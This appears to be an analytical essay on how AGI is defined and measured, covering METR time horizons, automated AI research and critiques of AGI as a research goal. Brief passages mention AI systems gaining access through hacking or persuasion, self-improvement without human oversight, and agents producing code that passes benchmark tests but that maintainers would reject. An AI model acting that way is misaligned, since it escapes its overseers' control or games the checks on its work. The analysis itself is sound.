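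A general score can predict performance on a new task even if no single underlying ability drives the scores, just as children's shoe size predicts their vocabulary because both increase with age. But whatever makes the scores rise together must also affect the new task. If scores rise together only because developers have worked on many tasks at once, a high general score is a good sign for those tasks and a poor guide to the ones developers have ignored. The ignored tasks are probably also the ones without benchmarks, where a prediction would be most valuable.

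The available tests can't settle whether generality predicts what AI systems can do, because they aren't a random sample of tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds a strong general factor, but interprets it as partly a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. It adds that existing tests hardly cover the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

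A general factor also reflects how models differ from each other, not how they compare with people. If every model scored 40 points lower on vision than on maths, the correlation between vision and maths would be the same as if there were no gap. A test on which every model scores zero has no correlation with anything, because the scores don't vary. Long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, would drop out of the analysis. Models can therefore show a very strong general factor and still have very uneven abilities.

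### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*, which compares models directly with people. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model works on them.

METR paid skilled programmers and other specialists to do the tasks, timed them, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

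log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, roughly METR's average for software tasks, each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes.

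Even within software, a task's length is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum author, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less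 than 10%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. They found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also cite a 2026 study of a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI success. For much ordinary work, a time horizon may therefore be a poor guide to what AI can do.

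Horizons differ widely between kinds of task. In its 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, METR found that the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, maths contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its ordinary screens and web pages. METR couldn't estimate a sensible horizon for answering questions about videos, because length hardly affected success.

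The growth rates were more alike. Horizons in the intellectual domains doubled every two to six months, and those for computer use grew at a similar pace from a much lower start. Tesla's self-driving software was the main exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Someone who knew only a model's software horizon in 2025 would have badly misjudged its ability to use a computer, but would have correctly expected that ability to improve rapidly.

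### General in an unexpected way

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, has argued that language models turned out to be general in a way that nobody expected. He suggests that if people had been told ten years earlier about an AI that could discuss almost anything, program expertly and answer science questions at PhD level, they would not have guessed that it would keep losing at tic-tac-toe. His explanation is that models have one kind of generality, because developers can train them to do an immense range of things, but lack another, the ability to learn widely once in use. He concludes that people should discuss specific abilities instead.

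His example looks dated in late 2026. Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, in the harness that preserved its reasoning, on games whose rules it had to work out while playing. The same model is unlikely to keep losing at tic-tac-toe. The result also weakens his distinction between training and use, though learning a short game is still much easier than learning a job. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, calls Astra a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns new environments.

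The weaknesses that researchers reported in November 2026 mostly involve judgement and messy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet these abilities are improving too. A year earlier METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, but it rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

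A similar gap appears in real jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The index may still rank the models correctly, because a model can be better than the others without being good enough for a job.

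*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% time horizons predicted from models' scores on Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside the companies. The predicted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are uncertain because they depend on extrapolating METR's trend, and METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

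### More general, or general enough

Knowing that one model is more general than another helps predict how they will compare on new tasks. A model that is far ahead on today's benchmarks will probably be ahead on a similar new one, and when the leading models improve quickly in one area, they usually improve in others. These predictions are less reliable for models with close scores, for tasks that developers have neglected, and for work whose results are hard to check. They are mainly about which model will do better and whether models will improve, not whether a model can do a particular job.

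A threshold called AGI needs stronger support. People could infer much about a system's other abilities from its crossing the threshold only if those abilities reached human level at roughly the same time. METR's figures give a rough idea of how far apart they might be. A domain with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than the leading domain's is five to seven doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, it would take about two years to reach the leading domain's current level. At the 20-month pace of self-driving, it would take nine to 11 years. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and even a factor of 1,000 would mean a lag of more than three years at the faster pace and more than 16 at the slower one. These estimates assume that the growth rates hold.

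The general scale has no natural threshold for AGI either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, in which the size of the steps depends on modelling assumptions. A score of 166 is higher than 164, but a two-point gain needn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. If AGI were defined as a score of at least 180, calling a model AGI would convey less information than reporting its score.

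An AGI threshold would be informative if something changed abruptly at that point, but the benchmark studies don't show any such change. It would also be informative if the definition were very demanding. An employer who knew that a system met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would know that it could do the great majority of non-physical work tasks. But that follows from the definition, not from any link between abilities, and testers would have to try the system on a large share of those tasks before they could confirm that it qualified.

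## Whether reaching AGI would be a turning point

The benchmark studies show no abrupt change in AI systems as they reach human level. Reaching that level could still have abrupt effects, much as a river can rise steadily for days and flood a town only when it tops the levee. People who want to plan for AGI usually expect such effects.

### The strategic argument

Their argument goes roughly like this:

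1. A sufficiently general AI system could take over most cognitive work.
2. Cognitive work includes AI research.
3. So once such a system exists, AI will improve faster, employers will need fewer people, and those who oversee AI will face more capable systems with less time to understand them.
4. Changes this large take a long time to prepare for, so governments and companies should plan for AGI before it arrives.

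Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wrote in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that developing AGI "promises to be a major event", and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* focuses on AI research and describes *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

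In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole debate about jobs depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, and do it better. If it will, theahura finds it "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left. But some jobs could remain even then, because a country may insist on human judges and patients may prefer human nurses, however good the machines are.

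Anyone who defines AGI as a system that can do most cognitive work can hardly reject the first two steps. The doubtful step is from what such a system could do to what would happen once it existed.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against this in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had recently released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools while it reasoned, and some commentators were calling it a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think this was crazy, but they denied that it mattered. They argued that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to do anything differently.

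Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss a nuclear explosion, and because the weapon affected the war and the balance of power almost immediately. They expect that nobody will be able to identify the moment AGI arrives, because no particular level of capability has special significance, and that its effects will come slowly, if at all.

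Few inventions would pass this test. Steam power changed the world without any single decisive day. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that AGI's arrival would be an *event*, but they don't deny that AI could eventually transform society as steam power did. In their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they count even electricity and the internet as "normal".

### From invention to use

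*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after its invention. It took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, because companies have to build useful products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to settle the law. They point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%, and was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

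They give a similar answer to the fear of sudden mass unemployment. As machines take over some tasks, those tasks become cheap, and people move to ones that machines can't yet do. Even in the long run, growth depends on the slowest sector. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They now treat such bottlenecks as a starting point and ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster.

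The historical comparison may overstate the delay. Factory owners had to rewire and rearrange their buildings to benefit from electricity, while a firm that already uses a language model can switch to a better one in an afternoon. And people can only move to new tasks while there are enough that they do better or more cheaply than machines. Under a strong definition of AGI, few such cognitive tasks would remain.

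Diffusion is also fastest inside the companies that build AI. An AI laboratory can use a new model to write code and run experiments before the public has heard of it, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. So slow diffusion is a good reason to expect slow effects on the wider economy, but a much weaker reason to expect AI research to stay at its old pace.

### Capability and power

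Narayanan and Kapoor respond differently to the fear that people would lose control of AGI, by distinguishing *capability* from *power*. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, which is a property of the system, and power as the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They think Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" conflates the two. It begins with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, and then adds ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. A company could build a system with all of those abilities without letting it order materials.

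On this view, no level of AI capability automatically makes people lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and want regulators to strengthen those incentives where necessary.

The distinction is a good one, since a system can be very capable without being in charge. But power and capability aren't independent. A system that is good at hacking or persuasion can get access that nobody meant to give it. People are also tempted to delegate to useful systems, and can hand over a lot of power this way without ever deciding to. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. They probably can't check each line as carefully as before, and some of that code presumably goes into building the next models.

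### Definitions and hindsight

The number of rival definitions is, for Narayanan and Kapoor, only a symptom. People care about AGI because of its effects, but they have to define it by properties of the system, and these are a poor guide to the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the definitions into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- *Effects on the world.* Whether AI meets the standard in OpenAI's charter depends partly on what society permits. If people refuse to let AI run large medical experiments on human subjects, for example, no AI can fully replace a medical researcher. Testing a system for this in a laboratory is therefore a category error.
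- *Internal workings.* Some researchers want to know whether a system understands and reasons as people do. They can't easily observe this, so they rely on behaviour, as in the Turing test, and then someone builds a machine that passes without the workings they hoped for.
- *Behaviour in tests.* Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmarks and aren't necessarily useful.

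METR's *Notes* give a good example of the problem with benchmarks. Recent AI agents wrote code that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can only tell in retrospect whether a system was AGI, because its effects will depend on decisions made after its release. They set the standard of knowledge too high. Doctors don't know how a new drug will work in every hospital, but they learn a lot in advance from a trial on a few thousand patients. Employers can likewise try an AI system on a sample of their real work, as Epoch AI did in 2026, and learn much more than they would from a benchmark.

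An event can be a turning point even if people recognise it only in retrospect, as with the start of the Industrial Revolution. Late recognition is a strong argument against using AGI to trigger a decision, since a contract or a law can't depend on something historians may take 20 years to agree on. But it doesn't make planning for AGI pointless, because people have more reason to prepare early if they may not notice when it arrives.

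### AGI as a network

The strategic argument seems to assume a single system that can do nearly everything. Eric Drexler questioned this in 2019 with his Comprehensive AI Services model, in which superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many specialised services working together than from one all-purpose agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, develops the idea under the name *patchwork AGI*.

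They give the example of a financial report. One agent looks for market news and company filings, another extracts the figures from them, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a fourth hands out the tasks and combines the results. Together they can produce a report that none could produce alone. A large and varied enough network of agents might do everything people can do, even if each agent alone fell well short of AGI.

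Tomašev and colleagues think economic incentives favour this. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers have a reason to build specialised models. How fast a network grows would depend on the cost of connecting agents and putting them to work. If common standards brought that cost close to zero, adoption could be very fast, which is another reason to be cautious about comparisons with electricity.

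AGI would then be what Tomašev and colleagues call a "state of affairs", and might have no clear moment of arrival. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on this, but draw the opposite lesson about safety. Most current safety methods test and train one model at a time, so they could miss dangerous abilities that exist only in the network. The change could also be quick if someone introduced a much better way to divide tasks among existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring what groups of agents can do together, including how often new combinations produce new abilities.

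It is hard to say when a network counts as AGI. Companies full of people and software can already do an enormous range of cognitive work, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that counting people as part of the network could make the idea trivial. They reply that a mixed network could still qualify, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow tasks while agents set the goals and coordinated the work. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, they describe a mature agent economy in which people mainly coordinate the work and check results. That gives people the coordinating role that the weaker sense of AGI reserves for agents.

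Most of the strategic argument still holds if AGI is a patchwork of many models. AI's effects on jobs and the pace of research depend on whether it can do the work, and it makes little difference whether one model does it or a thousand. But patchwork AGI undermines the idea that a laboratory could reach AGI by finishing a particular system.

### Seven times faster

If AI is already taking over part of AI research, models should be improving faster. Measurements from 2026 suggest they are, but the cause is harder to establish.

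*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

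The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the models improved enormously, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

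The graph also does not show that AI caused the change. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

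METR's study of Anthropic is more relevant because it examined causes. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the data also concern tasks with clear answers.

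Outsiders can't check the claim about causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The pseudonymous forum author nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may instead be a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, the year it introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Epoch AI also dates an earlier acceleration in capabilities to when developers began training reasoning models. The two explanations are partly compatible, because METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. They differ over what is keeping progress fast now, and METR has seen data on that question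 that nostalgebraist has not.

### Effects on the wider economy

Faster progress inside AI companies may not show up soon in economic statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even the internet barely affected GDP, and they would expect productivity to grow slowly for years after a company announced AGI. The strategic argument predicts large effects only once AI can do most cognitive work, so slow growth after such an announcement wouldn't refute it. But slow growth would be evidence against the combined view that AGI has already arrived, as Jensen Huang holds, and that its arrival transforms the economy immediately.

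Slow productivity growth would also be weak evidence about the future. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips before it rises because firms first spend heavily on reorganising around a new technology. But productivity would look just as poor if the technology were a disappointment.

Employment might be a better test of the two views. If AI reduced hiring for office work gradually as models improved, it could transform the labour market without any turning point. A sudden fall in hiring once models could do most office work would support the strategic argument, unless the fall had another cause, such as a recession.

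### Automated AI research as the turning point

Most of the dramatic consequences in the strategic argument come from automating AI research. A system that could do AI research might make the next system arrive sooner, even if it were bad at accounting, whereas one that replaced accountants and translators would disrupt many lives without having that effect. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that self-improvement might produce real discontinuities, and they called for early warning systems. They added that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, since either might exist without the other.

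By July 2026 defenders of the "normal technology" view had an explicit condition for it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, though he still denies that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. People on the other side of the debate have also shifted their attention to research. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that self-improvement without human oversight is the thing to avoid.

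Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress that doesn't depend on AGI. The company meets it if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a share filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

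Cotra also explains why researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. Models improve because companies use more computing power in training and because researchers find methods that use it more efficiently. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units with no faster growth in computing power, better methods would have to contribute three, so researchers would have to find them three times as fast.

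Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling progress with the same computing power then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra settles on about ten times as much, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. This means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many staff.

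The answer depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour counted for 70% and computing power for 30%, tripling progress would take only about five times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold increase in code to argue that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

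A gain of this size might not continue. AI research can speed itself up indefinitely only if each improvement in the models speeds up research more than using up easy ideas slows it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Data could be a bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and datasets of different years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The need for better data might slow automated research if the best new data has to come from people, though AI can also help select and clean data.

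Good research may also require much of what people mean by AGI. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI has improved much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If choosing a worthwhile question takes broad knowledge and good judgement, fully automated research and AGI might arrive at about the same time, and which one people planned for would matter less.

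But research doesn't have to be fully automated to speed up. In May 2026, METR criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before full automation. Even if people still chose the questions while AI wrote the code and ran the experiments, overseers would have less time to understand each new model.

Automated AI research is therefore a better candidate than AGI for the turning point in the pace of progress. People can measure a rate of progress without first agreeing on what intelligence is. But automated research has no clearer starting date than AGI, and if Cotra is right, Anthropic passed its own threshold without anything like an explosion. Generality still matters for the argument about jobs, because faster AI research would threaten most office workers only if the resulting systems could also do most office work.

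## AGI as the goal of AI research

Even if reaching AGI wouldn't be a turning point, it might still be a good goal for researchers. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argue that it isn't. A *north-star goal* is a single aim that sets the direction of a whole field, and they think AGI is a bad choice for one. Unlike LeCun, they don't claim that general intelligence is impossible, so their argument could hold even if AGI were built next year.

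### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose bad goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes each one worse. Giving up AGI won't solve a problem that AGI merely shares with the rest of machine learning.

The *illusion of consensus* arises when people use the same word and assume they share a goal. The paper's example is the many press articles and marketing materials that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025), an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, gives another. In a single conversation, the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, described AGI first as a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, but better, then as "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and finally as systems that can replace people in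 cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the last description could include calculators. Other contested goals have the same problem. Researchers now widely accept that fairness has incompatible mathematical definitions, and they recognized this without abandoning fairness as a goal. The illusion may also have weakened since the public arguments of September 2026.

AGI is also supposed to *supercharge bad science*, because vague goals lead to vague experiments. For example, some researchers took a model's ability to link specific objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking that this is what people mean by the word. Researchers also confuse showing that something works, which is engineering, with showing that it works for the reason they proposed, which is science. As Salvaggio puts it, a bridge that bears weight doesn't confirm a theory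 that bridges understand gravity. And they present exploratory work as if it had tested an idea stated in advance. But Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that these problems all exist independently of AGI, and that AGI only makes them worse.

Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they treat a goal as purely technical although it depends on social or political choices. One example is Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence, like health, involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable. There is a hidden choice in Legg and Hutter's formula, the choice of reference machine, but it isn't obviously political. OpenAI is much more open about its choice, since its charter explicitly makes economically valuable work the criterion. Researchers can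 presume value-neutrality whenever they measure something people care about. The mistake matters more for AGI, because a bad choice of values in a system meant to do most human work could affect nearly everything, whereas one in a spam filter affects people's email.

In a *goal lottery*, luck or incentives decide what researchers pursue. The paper gives the example of chasing top benchmark scores, which bring money and prestige but are a poor measure of how useful a model is. Another example is the decades in which researchers neglected deep learning while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules. Expert systems boomed in the 1980s, before the term AGI existed, so AGI can't have caused the boom. But the name does seem to attract extra attention. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that Chollet's ARC puzzles became another score to chase, with intense publicity.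 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 caused excitement even though it depended heavily on the harness, which supports their complaint.

*Generality debt* builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. It is named after technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by cutting corners now. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, such as handling many tasks or many kinds of data, and says that most papers don't specify which. Engineers can't easily test a system under standard operating conditions if it is supposed to work in any environment. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who works at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hendrix that developers call training data "general" instead of examining what is in it. This trap is the one most closely tied to AGI, but it comes from building general-purpose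 systems, so a company that renounced AGI and sold a chatbot for every purpose would also fall into it.

The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, is leaving affected communities and other disciplines out of decisions about goals. The paper's example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, an error that persisted more than eight years after it was discovered. That software was narrow AI, so AGI did not cause the error, but it could plausibly make exclusion worse. A system that is supposed to be an expert in everything seems to need no outside experts, and few institutions can afford the computing power for current attempts at AGI. Salvaggio adds that labour unions have had little input, although AGI is meant to transform work.

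Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a plausible case that AGI worsens these problems, but they support it with examples rather than comparisons. Researchers could match papers that present a model as a step towards AGI with papers on similar models that don't, then count how often each group states a testable hypothesis in advance.

### Many goals instead of one

The paper makes three recommendations:

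1. *Specific goals.* Researchers should say exactly what they are trying to achieve, so that others can judge whether it is worthwhile and whether they have achieved it.
2. *Many goals.* The field should pursue many aims by many routes, for example by spreading computing power more evenly among them.
3. *Wider participation.* Users, data annotators, experts from other fields and people affected by the results should help choose the goals.

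Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't reject unifying goals in principle, and say that strong consensus may be crucial for problems like the climate crisis. If AI researchers want a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is even vaguer than AGI. Nearly everyone can accept it while disagreeing about what benefits people, so it also creates an illusion of consensus. They want people to settle such disagreements through democratic deliberation, but then the deliberation would set the direction and the slogan would add little.

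They also consider the obvious alternative, which is to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They concede that "Levels of AGI" arguably mitigates the illusion of consensus and could help with value-neutrality, and that they can't rule out an account of AGI that mitigates the other problems too. They still prefer to drop the goal, for three reasons:

- People usually want AGI as a goal because it offers a single grand vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals.
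- However well anyone defines AGI, its cultural associations encourage hype, and let people project utopias or disasters onto it to support their calls for power and resources.
- Researchers pursuing AGI often lose sight of what people need.

The argument that pursuing AGI conflicts with their recommendations will persuade only readers who already accept those recommendations. The conflict is also avoidable, because an organisation can have one distant aim and many specific ones. Google DeepMind intends to build AGI, but it also built AlphaFold for a specific scientific task, predicting protein structures. Any grand technical goal can lead a laboratory to lose sight of people's needs, but the laboratory can guard against this by studying its users.

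The point about hype is the strongest. The announcements by Brockman and Huang showed that publishing careful definitions of AGI doesn't control how executives use the word. But abandoning the goal might not reduce hype for long, since companies could attach the same promises to "superintelligence".

Many AI researchers may already think that AGI shouldn't come first. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report in March 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. The choice is artificial, since a laboratory can pursue AGI and still care about risk. The sample may also be skewed. Only 31% of respondents chose to answer the questions on embodied AI, such as robots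 (AAAI, 2025), and if the questions on AGI were optional too, the people who answered them may be a self-selected group.

Expecting AGI is different from wanting it to guide research. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of AI researchers in which 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed.

### The case for one goal

Goertzel and Legg popularised the term AGI when much of the field had turned to narrow problems. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued for general systems in 2005 without using the term. In a passage that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reproduce, he hopes to automate most paid work with "general-purpose, educable systems" rather than special-purpose ones. Such systems could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Building a separate machine for each job would take thousands of projects, whereas a machine that can learn might need building only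 once.

Nilsson's bet has done well. General language models have outperformed many systems built for single tasks, and researchers have shifted towards studying them. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked papers at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Papers on machine translation with neural networks, once a defining topic there, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. These figures do not measure performance, but researchers would probably not have switched so fast if the general models had been worse.

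Goldfeder and colleagues instead argue for specialised systems. They accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods using more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. But they distinguish building in knowledge of a subject from concentrating on it. They argue that a future system for predicting protein shapes may need little built-in biology and still outperform a general system because it works only on proteins. They add that some general models already send each input to a specialised part of the network. This seems to support Nilsson's view more than theirs, since it means that one general system can contain many specialised parts.

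It is harder to tell whether aiming at AGI produced these models. OpenAI, whose charter commits it to AGI, built the GPT series, and its belief in generality may have kept it investing before the results were impressive. But it also relied on work by people with narrower aims. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from research on machine translation. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) points out that the chips that made deep learning practical were developed for video games. This history favours a field with many goals, but AGI can be one of them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the aim of the whole field, and their case for pluralism gives no reason why a few laboratories shouldn't pursue it.

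Another argument for AGI as a goal is that it inspires ambitious science. Salvaggio replies that the world already has plenty of ambitious problems for computing to work on. Someone who expects AGI soon could answer that building it is the quickest way to solve them, so the disagreement is partly about how soon AGI will arrive.

The position paper seems to have drawn no detailed published reply, but Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with it about having a single goal. They too would drop AGI as the north star, but they would replace it with superhuman adaptable intelligence. They also write that "Homogeneity kills research", but they think a field can share a goal while using different methods, and they expect theirs to encourage a variety of specialised systems.

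### Has research narrowed?

If the pursuit of AGI were crowding out other work, AI research should have become less varied. Klinger and colleagues measured the diversity of AI papers posted online up to August 2020, based on how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were from each other. They found that diversity had stagnated toward the end of that period, even though the number of papers was growing very quickly. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research.

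More recent evidence points towards convergence. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. They found that computer science papers became steadily more alike, while those in mathematics and physics did not, and they attribute this to researchers concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Some of the similarity could come from format, because computer science papers also adopted more standard section headings over the same decade. The study covers all of computer science, not only AI.

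Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year on language models at five leading AI conferences up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers at these conferences rose from less than 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025. But the conferences also grew, so the number of papers on other topics nearly doubled over the same period, from about 8,400 to 16,100.

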